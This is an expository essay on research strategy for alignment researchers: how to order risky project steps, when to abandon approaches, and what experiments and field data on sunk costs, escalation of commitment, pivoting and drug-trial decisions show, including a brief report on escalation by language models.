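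A team can start with a brute-force version of a method, which is slow to run but easy to write. For instance, to find which parts of a small model produce a behaviour, the team can switch them off one at a time before developing a faster approximation. If the slow version finds nothing useful, the fast one isn't worth building. If it does, the team can check the fast version against its results. Steinhardt recommends this mainly when the fast version would be tedious to write but the team is confident it can be done.

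In mathematics, a simulation can test a claim before anyone tries to prove it. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole n from 0 to 39, but a computer finds at once that n = 40 gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. A simulation without failures is only partial evidence, since a search that stopped at 39 would have encouraged someone to try to prove that the formula always gives primes.

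A counterexample can rule out a method of proof even when the theorem is true. Suppose someone wants to show that the difference between two quantities stays bounded, and plans to bound each quantity separately. That plan fails if the quantities can be n + 1 and n, which both grow forever, but the theorem can still be true because their difference is always 1.

Steinhardt also suggests asking whether an argument would still work under different assumptions. For example, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, always reaches a maximum. A proof of this that never uses the endpoints must contain a mistake, because it would also apply to the interval without them, where f(x) = x has no maximum.

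### Deciding that an approach is a dead end

A project with three steps and ten possible methods for each has 1,000 combinations. If a researcher can test each step separately, 30 trials are enough, but often one wrong choice hides that the other two were right. Steinhardt therefore tries to rule out whole approaches instead of single combinations.

Ordering steps so that failure shows early requires separating an approach from any one implementation of it. For example, training a model on altered copies of its data is an approach, and rotating every image by ten degrees is one implementation. Steinhardt observes that someone who says an approach didn't work may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. If one in ten implementations of a sound approach would work, a single failure lowers a 50% belief that the approach is sound to only 47%, whereas an argument that every implementation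 must fail for the same reason lowers it to zero.

When something fails, Steinhardt asks why, so that he can avoid similar attempts or find a way around the obstacle. He once spent months on several approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to see this within a couple of weeks. This is also why he has doubts about publishing unexplained negative results.

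He doesn't rule out an approach just because he has lost motivation or feels it won't work. He treats pessimism as a reason to look for a proof that the approach must fail. If he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

This is a good standard for declaring an approach impossible, but it is too strict for deciding whether to continue. In the breakthrough model, the team stops after five months without a breakthrough, even though it still gives its approach a 25% chance of being workable. A team that waited for an argument that its approach was doomed could spend years on something merely unlikely to work. A team that stops because of the odds should record that reason, so that others don't mistake the decision for a refutation.

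Blaming the implementation can be reasonable if the explanation is specific. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on the larger model Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They traced this to weak signals from the model's own preferences between answers. They suspected that their way of eliciting those preferences was at fault, since they had asked only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suggested letting the model reason first. Another team can test that explanation. If the richer method also failed, the case against the approach would be much stronger. (Checking for bugs and poor tuning is a subject of its own.)

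### Guessed probabilities and dependent steps

Both ordering rules need probabilities that researchers can only guess. Steinhardt says he made up the numbers in his examples, and in practice he sorts steps into rough bands. He is more confident in his time estimates, which are off by about 30% on average after practice.

Experts can be poor at predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Majority votes of five experts were right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but those experts were chosen by their scores on the same questions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results reached 64.4%. The experts spent about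 nine minutes on each pair, and someone who knows their own project well may do better at judging its steps.

Large errors in the estimates often don't change the best order. In the proof with three lemmas, B should come first as long as its chance of failure is above 15%, well below the guess of 40%. When two ratios are close, choosing the wrong order makes little difference. In Steinhardt's main example, if failure shows only at the end of a step, the wrong order adds only 6 minutes to an expected 246. Overconfidence about a slow step is more serious. If the routine lemma A actually failed 70% of the time, leaving it until last would waste 1.2 days on average.

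The rules also assume that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose steps X and Y both succeed if an assumption is true and both fail if it is false, and the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. X takes two days and Y takes three. A third step, Z, takes four days and independently fails 40% of the time. Sorting by the ratio gives the order X, Y, Z, which takes 5.5 days on average. But once X has succeeded, Y cannot fail, so Z should come before Y, which reduces the average to 4.9 days.

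Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when outcomes can depend on one another in any way, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This matters little for a typical research project, because a computer can compare every order of ten steps. The team will find it harder to estimate how strongly the steps depend on one another.

Many projects also lack a fixed definition of success. Steinhardt acknowledges that researchers often want to know how interesting a problem they can solve, rather than whether one particular problem is solvable. If a team can replace a failed step or publish the finished parts, its early work on easy steps isn't wasted, and the order matters less.

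The evidence that the whole approach raises productivity is mostly Steinhardt's own experience. He made little progress for over a year before adopting it, and afterwards completed one project every four months on average. He expects it to at least double the output of readers who don't already work this way. However, he says other changes contributed to his own improvement, and he may also have become a better researcher. He credits sorting alone with a two- to threefold gain in efficiency, but in the three-lemma example the best order is only about 1.5 times as efficient as starting with the easiest lemma.

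## Experiments on sunk costs and escalation of commitment

A kill criterion or a pilot saves time only if the team stops when the result is bad. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do stop. Some of their experiments are about the sunk-cost effect, in which people are more willing to continue because they have already spent money, time or effort. Others are about escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action, often because they chose it themselves. The difference matters because handing the decision to a colleague may help if people persist because the choice was theirs, but it helps less if the colleague is equally swayed by the months already spent.

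### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. The company could give $10 million in extra research and development funding to only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students studied the figures, chose a division and wrote a short justification. The other half read that another executive had already chosen.

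Staw then moved the story forward five years. Some students learned that the funded division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the opposite. The company now had another $20 million, which the students could split between the divisions.

Students who had chosen a division themselves and then saw it fail gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously funded division between $8 million and $10 million on average. Staw explained the difference as self-justification, since more money might still prove the first decision right.

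The task gives no basis for calling $13 million the wrong amount, since a struggling division may need research money more than a healthy one, and the students had no figures for what another million would achieve. The evidence of bias is that students who had made the first choice behaved differently from those who had inherited it, although both groups saw the same results.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because everyone who made the first choice had picked the division they believed in, whereas many who inherited a choice would have picked the other one. Some of the extra money may therefore reflect different opinions of the divisions. Similarly, a researcher may stay with a method partly because the argument that led them to choose it still seems good.

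### Arkes and Blumer's sunk-cost studies

Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied how much people had already spent instead of who had made the decision. In one of their questions, someone has paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and expects to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. The trips turn out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket is refundable. Of 61 people, 33 chose the more expensive Michigan trip.

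Another question, which resembles a decision about research, describes a company that has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar cannot detect when a rival starts selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. In a second version, the rival sells the same plane, but the company has not started its own, and an employee suggests spending the last $1 million of its research funds on one. Only 10 of 60 people agreed.

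The sunk cost accounts for only part of the gap between 85% and 17%. In the first version $1 million buys a finished plane, while in the second it may not be enough. Being nearly finished is a legitimate reason to continue, because it lowers the remaining time T in the rule pV > rT. Several researchers, including Conlon and Garland (1993), argued that experiments had not separated the amount spent from closeness to completion.

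Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment at a university theatre. They randomly gave some season-ticket buyers a discount and charged the others the full $15. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price attended about 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference disappeared in the second half.

Their most worrying result for researchers is that people who had already invested in a project gave it a higher chance of success than people who judged the same project without having invested. A researcher could apply the rule pV > rT in good faith and still get the wrong answer, because the months already spent have raised their estimate of p.

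### Meta-analyses of the effect

Roth and colleagues (2015) combined 98 measurements of how monetary sunk costs affect decisions, from research published between 1976 and 2013. On average, a larger sunk cost shifted decisions by 0.50 standard deviations. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing an unfinished project. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

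Suppose we pick at random one person who faced a large sunk cost and one who faced a small one or none. If willingness to continue is normally distributed in both groups, an effect of 0.44 means the first person will be more willing to continue about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Time had opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. People felt less bound to use a ticket when they had paid for it long ago. With projects, the sunk-cost effect was strongest when the decision came long after the first investment. Roth and colleagues caution that longer projects usually take more effort as well as more money, so they could not isolate the cause. If the pattern holds in research, a direction that has run for years needs a sceptical review more than a six-week project does.

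Training in economics did not significantly reduce the effect in either kind of decision. Results varied between experiments by much more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

Researchers may also have left studies that found no effect unpublished, which would make the average too high. By the formula Roth and colleagues use, it would take roughly 150 missing results averaging zero to lower the average effect to 0.2. Missing studies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they may explain some of it.

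*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers only 20 experiments but is closer to alignment work, much of which is writing software. It reports a large effect overall and a larger one for IT projects.

Sunk costs are only one suggested cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to compare many causes and the theories behind them. According to the Project Management Institute article *The psychology of project termination*, researchers had studied sunk costs, self-justification and closeness to completion in considerably more detail than other causes. The amount of research on a cause does not show how strong it is, and closeness to completion need not be a bias.

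### Replications of Staw's experiment

The evidence for Staw's finding is weaker than the evidence for the sunk-cost effect. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his task in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to the previously funded product if it had done well, and whether they had chosen it themselves made no detectable difference. Escalation also did not depend on skill with numbers or on the tendency to check an intuitive answer.

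Białek and colleagues' replication left out the original experiment's written justification because it was not part of Staw's hypothesis and because writing might improve people's memory of the material. The omission may matter, because if people escalate to justify themselves, writing down their reasons could be part of what commits them. Researchers routinely do this in grant applications and project proposals.

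Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two further experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* FORRT's online register of replications lists the outcome for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, as mixed. In June 2025, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* reported partial support for Staw from a preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers had committed to beforehand.

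Older attempts also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in marketing decisions, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants. Personal responsibility may therefore increase escalation under some conditions, but nobody has established which ones. A lab shouldn't assume that the person who started a project is unable to judge it.

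### Sunk time

Most of the classic experiments concern money, whereas researchers mainly spend time. Roth and colleagues excluded studies of sunk time unless the time was given a monetary value. Soman (2001) reported that sunk time has much less influence than sunk money, and suggested that people find it harder to keep accounts of time than of money.

In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's experiments with 821 American adults. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the team collected data.

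In one task, participants imagined holding tickets for a play and a rock concert. They preferred the concert, but the play had cost them more. When the cost was money, 48.2% chose the play, compared with 13.3% when it was time. This supports Soman's view that sunk time influences people less than sunk money, although the gap in his own study was wider, at 61.7% against 4.8%.

Another task, much closer to a research decision, gave a different result. Participants imagined entering a competition for inventors with either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump. They learned that last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine, which made the engine less attractive. In some versions, they had already spent a lot of time or money on the engine, while in others they had spent nothing on either design. Finishing either design would take the same resources.

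| Experiment and type of cost | Chose the engine after investing in it | Chose the engine with nothing invested |
|---|---|---|
| Soman, time | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Soman, money | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Petrov and colleagues, time | 34.5% | 7.1% |
| Petrov and colleagues, money | 31.0% | 10.9% |

In the replication, sunk time raised the share who stayed with the engine by 27 percentage points and sunk money raised it by 20. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that time has the stronger effect. It does contradict the idea that people ignore time already spent on a project. Closeness to completion might explain the radar plane result, but it cannot explain this one because the remaining work was equal.

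About two thirds of the participants who imagined having invested time switched to the pump. Because they had only imagined the work, they had none of the skills or attachment that months of real work would have produced.

A tendency of this size could still greatly reduce a project's value. If the team in the earlier ten-month example ignored 27% of the bad results from its perfect pilot, the project's value would fall from 3.2 months of ordinary work to about 1.3. The 27% comes from a question about an imaginary rocket engine, so this calculation only illustrates the possible scale of the loss.

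Experiments with real effort or real choices have produced less consistent results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had participants earn a lottery by completing a task, then offered to exchange it for one that was better by any standard. Twenty-three percent of participants kept the worse lottery. The researchers attributed only about a third of the effect to people's tendency to overvalue what they already own.

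Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical questions but did the opposite when they made actual decisions. In a computer game designed by Friedman and colleagues (2007), participants spent part of their budget travelling to an island to dig for treasure. Most ignored that cost when deciding whether to keep digging.

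### Social rewards for persisting

People may also escalate because others think better of them for it. In four experiments and a replication, Umphres (2020) asked 2,754 American adults to judge how decision makers acted after an initial investment. Participants rated those who escalated as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment.

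Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022), in *Staying the Course*, tested whether this good opinion led people to entrust more money to those who escalated. In three experiments with 3,888 people, participants entrusted 29% more money to those who had escalated than to those who had not. People who escalated also behaved in a more trustworthy way, so the extra trust was at least partly justified.

These results support Doody's point that finishing what one started can protect a reputation. A junior researcher who keeps going with a weak project may become a more attractive collaborator, even though the project produces little. The supervisor or funder pays for most of the wasted months, so the two sides can reasonably disagree about when to stop.

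The participants, however, came from the general public. Researchers may belong to a community that admires people for quitting, as the contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum feared, and social pressure could then lead them to end good projects too early. A supervisor can reduce the pressure both to continue and to quit by asking for the reasons behind a decision before praising it.

### Experiments on remedies

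Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation, each with a different group of business students. The students divided a brewery's marketing money between two products, learned that their first choice had done badly, and then divided a larger sum.

Students invested less in a failing product if they had set minimum targets before seeing the results. They also invested less when told that others would judge how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, or when the experiment made failure less threatening to them.

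The minimum target is the closest laboratory equivalent of a kill criterion, and this result is the most direct experimental support for using one. But the students made only one further decision, in a single session, whereas a researcher has months in which to lower the target or decide that the test was unfair. The experiment also can't show how often a target would end a project that deserved to continue, because the scenario included no later success that the students could miss by stopping.

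Heath (1995) found that people who set a budget often stop when they have spent it, even when spending more would be worthwhile. A rule based only on total time would likewise stop a team two weeks from a valuable result. A kill criterion that names a result as well as a date is less likely to cause this mistake.

Replacing the decision maker is a more drastic remedy. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested it in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation* on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, using a scenario that the firm's managers had helped write. In the scenario, a division had authorised $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 when the customer seemed likely to choose a competitor. The employees could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000.

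Continuing was a poor bet, since it cost $40,000 and had an expected return of $20,000. Of those told that they had authorised the spending themselves, 30 out of 60 continued, compared with 26 out of 58 of those told that a predecessor had authorised it. A new decision maker therefore made little difference overall.

The feedback made a larger difference, though only among people responsible for the original decision. Of these, 21 of 31 continued when the scenario described their judgement as good despite the disappointing outcome, compared with 9 of 29 when it described their judgement as poor. Reassurance made them less likely to stop. Barton and colleagues had expected the opposite, and Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross had recommended reassurance to managers as a way to make stopping easier.

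This conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding that a less threatening failure reduces escalation. One possible reason is that the employees took praise for the original decision as a sign that the project itself was still sound. A supervisor who wants to reassure a researcher could say that the project was a reasonable bet in January, but that the results since then have made it a bad one.

Replacing reassurance with blame is risky because a researcher who expects blame has a reason to report bad results late or make them sound better than they are. Barton and colleagues gave every participant accurate information, whereas a real supervisor depends on the team to report bad results. Staw and Ross had also recommended rewarding honest reports as much as successful outcomes, but the experiment did not test that advice.

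A newcomer may also respond to somebody else's sunk costs. Białek and colleagues describe work by Olivola (2018) in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time, effort and money into it. A colleague reviewing a project could similarly be reluctant to end it because a friend had spent two years on it. An outside reviewer can still raise questions the team has missed, but the experiments don't show that handing over the decision reliably removes the sunk-cost bias.

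Teaching people about alternatives is easier than either remedy, but Petrov and colleagues found no benefit from it. In their version of the ticket task, some participants first read a passage explaining opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. Their preferences hardly differed from those of participants who hadn't read it. A short passage may be too weak a test of teaching, and naming the specific project one would otherwise start could work better than explaining the principle.

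Setting a criterion in advance has better experimental support than replacing the decision maker or teaching the theory, though much of that support comes from one experiment with students. Setting one is still worthwhile because it takes about an hour, and a team can revise the criterion openly if it learns something new.

### Escalation in language models

AI agents now carry out some research, so it also matters whether they stop when they should. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave language models a two-stage investment task modelled on Staw's and ran it 6,500 times.

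In 4,000 of the trials, a model either made the investment decision itself or advised someone else on it. The models mostly weighed costs against benefits and showed very little escalation. In another 500 trials, models discussed the decision with one another. They escalated 99.2% of the time when they were equals and 46.2% of the time when one had authority over the other.

In the remaining 2,000 trials, the prompt combined several organisational and personal pressures to persist. The models gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of the money, compared with 50% under an even split.

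Staw's experiment is famous, so the models may have done well in the simple version partly because they had read about it and recognised the expected answer. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, on the same task, escalation was almost absent in one setting and almost universal in another. A team that lets several agents decide together whether to drop a line of research should test that arrangement, even if each agent makes sensible decisions alone.

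### From students to expert researchers

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented scenarios that let the experimenter give two groups exactly the same prospects and vary only what they have already spent. In a real lab, a two-year-old project also differs from a new one in its code, its data and what the team has learned. An observer can rarely tell whether the team is continuing because of those assets or because of the time already spent.

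The same simplicity makes it hard to apply the results to experts. A participant spends a few minutes on an imaginary company, loses nothing by being wrong and cannot run another test. Most experiments also record whether people continue or how much they invest, but not how many months too late they would stop. In the breakthrough model, stopping three months late reduced the project's value only slightly, while stopping ten months late eliminated it. These experiments can't show which delay is more typical of researchers.

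There is little evidence on experienced people. Among the studies of continuing projects, Roth and colleagues had only three samples of non-students familiar with economic decisions. Students showed a somewhat larger effect than other people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment by Barton and colleagues is a rare one with a realistic scenario, and nearly half of the employees of the engineers' firm took the losing bet.

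Experience may also distort judgment. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers to compare two earlier mistakes, persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one. The mistakes had different effects on how far the managers escalated their commitment to their next project. A supervisor's advice to continue or quit may therefore partly reflect which of these mistakes they made last.

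The most encouraging result comes from oil exploration. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked experienced petroleum geologists whether they would pay for another well after a series of dry ones. The more money the geologists had lost on dry wells, the less willing they were to continue, because they had lowered their estimate of the chance of finding oil. They treated each failure as evidence about the site, as the breakthrough model recommends.

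Alignment researchers can do the same when a failed experiment clearly counts against their method. But a detector's poor performance is harder to interpret than a dry well, because the training code might have a bug. The more ways there are to excuse a failure, the more a researcher's attachment to the project can influence their judgment.

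## Data on how laboratories and scientists drop and switch projects

Records from laboratories, journals and drug companies show how experts choose between projects when years of work and real money are at stake. However, experts who switch projects may differ from those who stay.

### Protein laboratories and their million trials

Between 2000 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion on a programme to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its laboratories ran 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed. A trial has several stages, and a failure at any stage means starting again. Zhuo, whose study also supplied the UCB1 formula, used the records to infer how the four largest laboratories chose their next trial.

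The laboratories had no written rule for choosing trials, so Zhuo first reconstructed their beliefs about which trials would succeed. The laboratories had published the machine-learning methods they used to predict success from a protein's properties, and Zhuo trained similar models on the trials that had finished by each date. Zhuo then wrote down ten candidate rules, each of which scores every possible trial and selects those with the highest scores. Zhuo fitted each rule's settings to make the laboratories' real choices as likely as possible. For instance, if a laboratory often tried new proteins while more promising ones were available, the fitted rule would place a higher value on exploration.

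The rule that fitted best scores a trial as

expected reward + √(a/n) − b·d,

where n is 1 for the first trial on a protein, 2 for the second and so on, d is the time since the last trial on it, and a and b are estimated from the choices. The bonus for exploration is largest for an untested protein and shrinks with each attempt. This matches what the laboratories did. Every protein got at least one trial and the median protein got exactly one, while a single protein at the Midwest laboratory got 1,465. When Zhuo fitted the rule to earlier years and applied it to later ones, it gave an average probability of 73–87% to trials the laboratories went on to run and under 1% to those they did not. A greedy rule, which simply picks the highest expected reward, gave 49–64% to the trials they ran.

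The last term makes a neglected protein less attractive over time, whereas UCB1 would make it more attractive, so a protein that failed early would probably stay untouched. A single failure is weak evidence when success is this rare, but moving on can still be sensible when there are tens of thousands of other proteins to try. The laboratories never formally abandoned a protein. Each one stayed on the list until they solved it, and they occasionally returned to one years later.

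Zhuo then simulated the reward that other rules would have produced from 2005 to 2015. The table sets the reward from each laboratory's own inferred rule at 100. The New York figures are the least reliable, because many of that laboratory's dates are missing or out of order.

| Laboratory | Greedy | Try each protein once, then greedy | Greedy with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 125 | 128 | 178 |
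| Midwest | 29 | 57 | 191 |
| Northeast | 35 | 54 | 228 |
| New York | −3 | 63 | 303 |

The California laboratory could have gained 28% by trying each new protein once and then committing to the most promising. The other three did best with the rule they already seemed to follow. The greedy rule was never the best one a laboratory could have used at the time, although it would still have beaten the California laboratory's own choices. Zhuo had only four laboratories to compare, so cannot explain why California differs.

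The last column shows how much the laboratories lost by not knowing which proteins would work. If they had known, they would have had little reason to explore. But when Zhuo added the largest errors tested to the perfect predictions, the reward at the Midwest laboratory fell by 61% under the greedy rule and by only 5% under the exploring rule. Alignment researchers' predictions are probably closer to the error-filled ones than to the perfect ones, given that experts in a neighbouring field predicted published results no better than chance. They therefore have reason to try several approaches briefly before committing to one.

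Estimates of these gains depend on a model of how proteins would have responded to trials that nobody ran. The main result of *Exploit or Explore* (Zhuo, 2022), an earlier version of the study, was that the laboratories would have produced 51% less without exploration. The later version gives no overall figure, and its results differ greatly between laboratories.

### The pivot penalty

A protein laboratory can switch to another protein with the same equipment and skills, but moving to a new topic usually requires additional equipment or skills. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied such moves in 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents.

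They measured the size of a pivot by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the same researcher cited over the previous three years. Each set of citations becomes a vector with one entry per journal. If u is the old vector and v the new one, the size of the pivot is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Hill and colleagues' measure of a pivot is 0 when a researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 when they cite none of the same journals. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has made a pivot of 0.5. For patents, the measure uses the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

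Three papers on COVID-19 from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had worked on a related coronavirus scored 0.18, one who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza scored 0.51, and one who had modelled urban crime scored 0.95.

Papers with the smallest pivots receive about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest receive about 55% fewer. Switching to a new broad field is associated with a roughly 40% lower chance of writing a paper among the 5% most cited. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots appear in a journal or similar venue within five years, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest. The pattern holds in 93.5% of the 153 fields tested.

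Most changes of project within alignment are short moves on this scale. A researcher who drops one interpretability method for another still works on language models and reads much of the same literature. Papers that stay within their author's broad field still have an average pivot of about 0.5, so some movement is normal. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher and found that an extra 0.1 of pivot went with a fall of about half a percentage point in the chance of reaching the top 5%. The base rate is 5%, so the new project would need to be only about a tenth more promising to make up for that. A theoretical physicist entering alignment would face a much larger penalty.

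We can't calculate an alignment researcher's penalty this precisely, however, because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. A computer scientist who cites the same conference every year can therefore appear to have switched topics. Hill and colleagues think this may explain why three small computing fields show no penalty, although the larger ones do.

Citations are also a poor measure of usefulness. An alignment result that persuades one company to fix a flawed safety test could attract few citations, and a popular method could be cited hundreds of times without making any model safer. Still, patents that draw on distant knowledge have lower market value as well as fewer citations, which suggests that the penalty is not just academic fashion.

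### Lost expertise, unfamiliar readers or selection

Someone considering a pivot needs to know what causes the penalty. If newcomers lack expertise, their work will be slower or worse. If readers overlook newcomers, the work may be just as useful but cited less. If researchers with weaker records pivot more often, the average penalty overstates the effect of pivoting itself.

In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, going from the smallest possible pivot to the largest lowered the chance of a top-5% paper by 7.5 percentage points. When researchers were compared only with themselves, the drop was 4.1 points, so selection seems to account for a good part of the 7.5-point drop. Some selection may remain even in that comparison, since people may pivot furthest when their usual work is going badly.

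*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) used data from a single US institution and found that PhD applicants changing discipline had slightly weaker academic records than other applicants. Among those who enrolled, an average-sized change was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time and no reliable gain in the impact of their publications.

Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal to test how much of the penalty comes from unfamiliar readers. The penalty shrank by another 26%, to 3.1 points, so different audiences may explain part of it. But papers in one journal have also passed the same editors, so the comparison hides some real differences in quality. Lost expertise remains a plausible cause of the rest. Large pivots tend to combine sources in unusual ways and rely little on established combinations, but controlling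 for this hardly reduced the penalty.

Hill and colleagues also looked for events that pushed researchers to pivot. They identified 18,505 researchers who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted, and compared them with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's pivots grew by 0.037 and their chance of a top-5% paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the retraction lowered that chance only by making researchers pivot, an extra 0.1 of pivot would lower it by 1.9 points, several times the estimate from ordinary pivots.

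That assumption is doubtful, because a retraction also destroys results that people had planned to build on. The same method applied to failed replications in psychology implies that the largest possible pivot would lower the chance of success by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. More importantly for someone deciding whether to leave, the comparison group had not lost results it planned to build on. The findings therefore show that people do worse when they move after their topic collapses, but not that they would have done better by staying.

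The pandemic drew people towards a new topic instead of pushing them out of an old one. Large pivots were still associated with publication in less prestigious journals. Hill and colleagues used journal prestige as their measure because the papers had had little time to collect citations. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors than was typical for their fields. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but the penalty for pivoting remained. It appeared in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. An urgent topic may soften the penalty in some fields, though smaller samples would also produce more exceptions by chance.

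Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report an outside evaluator's concern that the study by Hill and colleagues did too little to explore the benefits of pivoting, which may come later. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they counted citations over two, five or ten years, but those counts cover only the paper that makes the move. If a researcher enters a new area with a weak first paper and writes an excellent third one, the third counts as a small pivot, and the analysis does not attribute its success to the original move. The penalty is therefore better evidence about the first project after a move than about a change of research direction, whose benefits may take several projects to appear.

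### When the decision makers depend on one drug

Drug companies face a series of formal decisions to continue or stop. Phase I trials mainly test a drug's safety, Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials do so on a much larger scale. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared how early-stage and mature companies handled 235 experimental cancer drugs. The early-stage companies had no product on the market and usually only one or two drugs in development, while the mature companies had many.

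They describe the decision with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the payoff if it does, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. The company should continue if

pX − I ≥ A.

A manager whose job or expertise depends on the drug also gains a private benefit b from continuing, and so goes ahead if pX − I + b ≥ A, where p is the chance of success, X is the value of success, I is the cost of the trial and A is the price the drug would sell for if the company gave it up. Suppose the trial costs $24 million, success is worth $100 million and the company could instead sell the drug for $2 million. The company should require at least a 26% chance of success, but a manager who values continuing at $10 million would go ahead at 16%.

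Guedj and Scharfstein predicted that early-stage companies would start more Phase II trials and get worse results from them, and they found both.

| | Early-stage companies | Mature companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Drugs that moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |

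Early-stage companies with large cash reserves moved 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, but only one of those 31 drugs reached Phase III. Early-stage companies with little cash behaved more like mature companies, perhaps because they had to persuade outside investors first. Ample funding can therefore prolong weak projects if nobody outside the team has to approve the next stage.

Mature companies may also be better at developing drugs. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) found that established companies still outperformed new biotechnology firms after correcting for differences in how they chose drugs to test, so reluctance to stop is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The private benefit b could also represent overoptimism, which would produce the same pattern without self-interest.

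A small company may be right, by its own standards, to continue a drug project. In the rule pV > rT, its staff have a low r because they have no other drug to work on, while its shareholders have a higher r because they can invest elsewhere. The same conflict can arise between a funder and an alignment start-up built around one technique, or between a supervisor and a student whose thesis depends on a single method. Starting a small second project before the first is in trouble would raise the researchers' r and make it easier for them to stop the first.

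This fits the earlier finding that a new decision maker made little difference in an experiment with engineers' colleagues. Neither the original managers nor their successors in that scenario would have lost their livelihood by stopping the project. The drug data suggest that whether the decision maker has something else to work on matters more than whether they are new.

Guedj (2005), in *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, studied 4,057 drugs at 40 large companies, including 447 developed under contract with a smaller company. The large companies continued the contracted drugs more often than their own, but the contracted drugs succeeded less often. Other research disagrees about whether licensed drugs do worse. Guedj suggests that rigid contracts made it harder to respond when circumstances changed. A grant that pays only for the originally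 proposed method could plausibly create the same problem.

### The limits of comparison in a small field

An alignment version of these studies would need many finished projects. A researcher would need about 60 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in rates of progress to Phase III, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the smaller gap in rates of progress to Phase II would take about 150 in each group. Projects in the same research direction often share a premise, and those that do would count as fewer independent cases.

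The protein laboratories could also learn from repetition. The four largest each ran between 23 and 65 trials a day, all with the same kind of outcome, and used the failures to improve their predictions for similar proteins. An alignment team may finish two or three projects a year, each on a different question and a different model. It can still try several things briefly before committing to one, but it has too few results to estimate how large its own bonus for exploration should be.

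Even in the protein programme, people disagreed about what to count. From 2005 the NIH set each large laboratory a target of 200 structures a year. By 2008 biologists were complaining that the laboratories neglected medically important proteins, and the NIH changed its priorities. Zhuo's simulations use the value implied by each laboratory's own choices, so a rule that scores well may still have produced the wrong structures. Alignment researchers disagree more deeply, since some think that entire directions are worthless. They could agree on every fact about a finished project, yet some might record it as a success and others as one that should have stopped in its first month.

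## Telling a bug or poor tuning from a method that does not work

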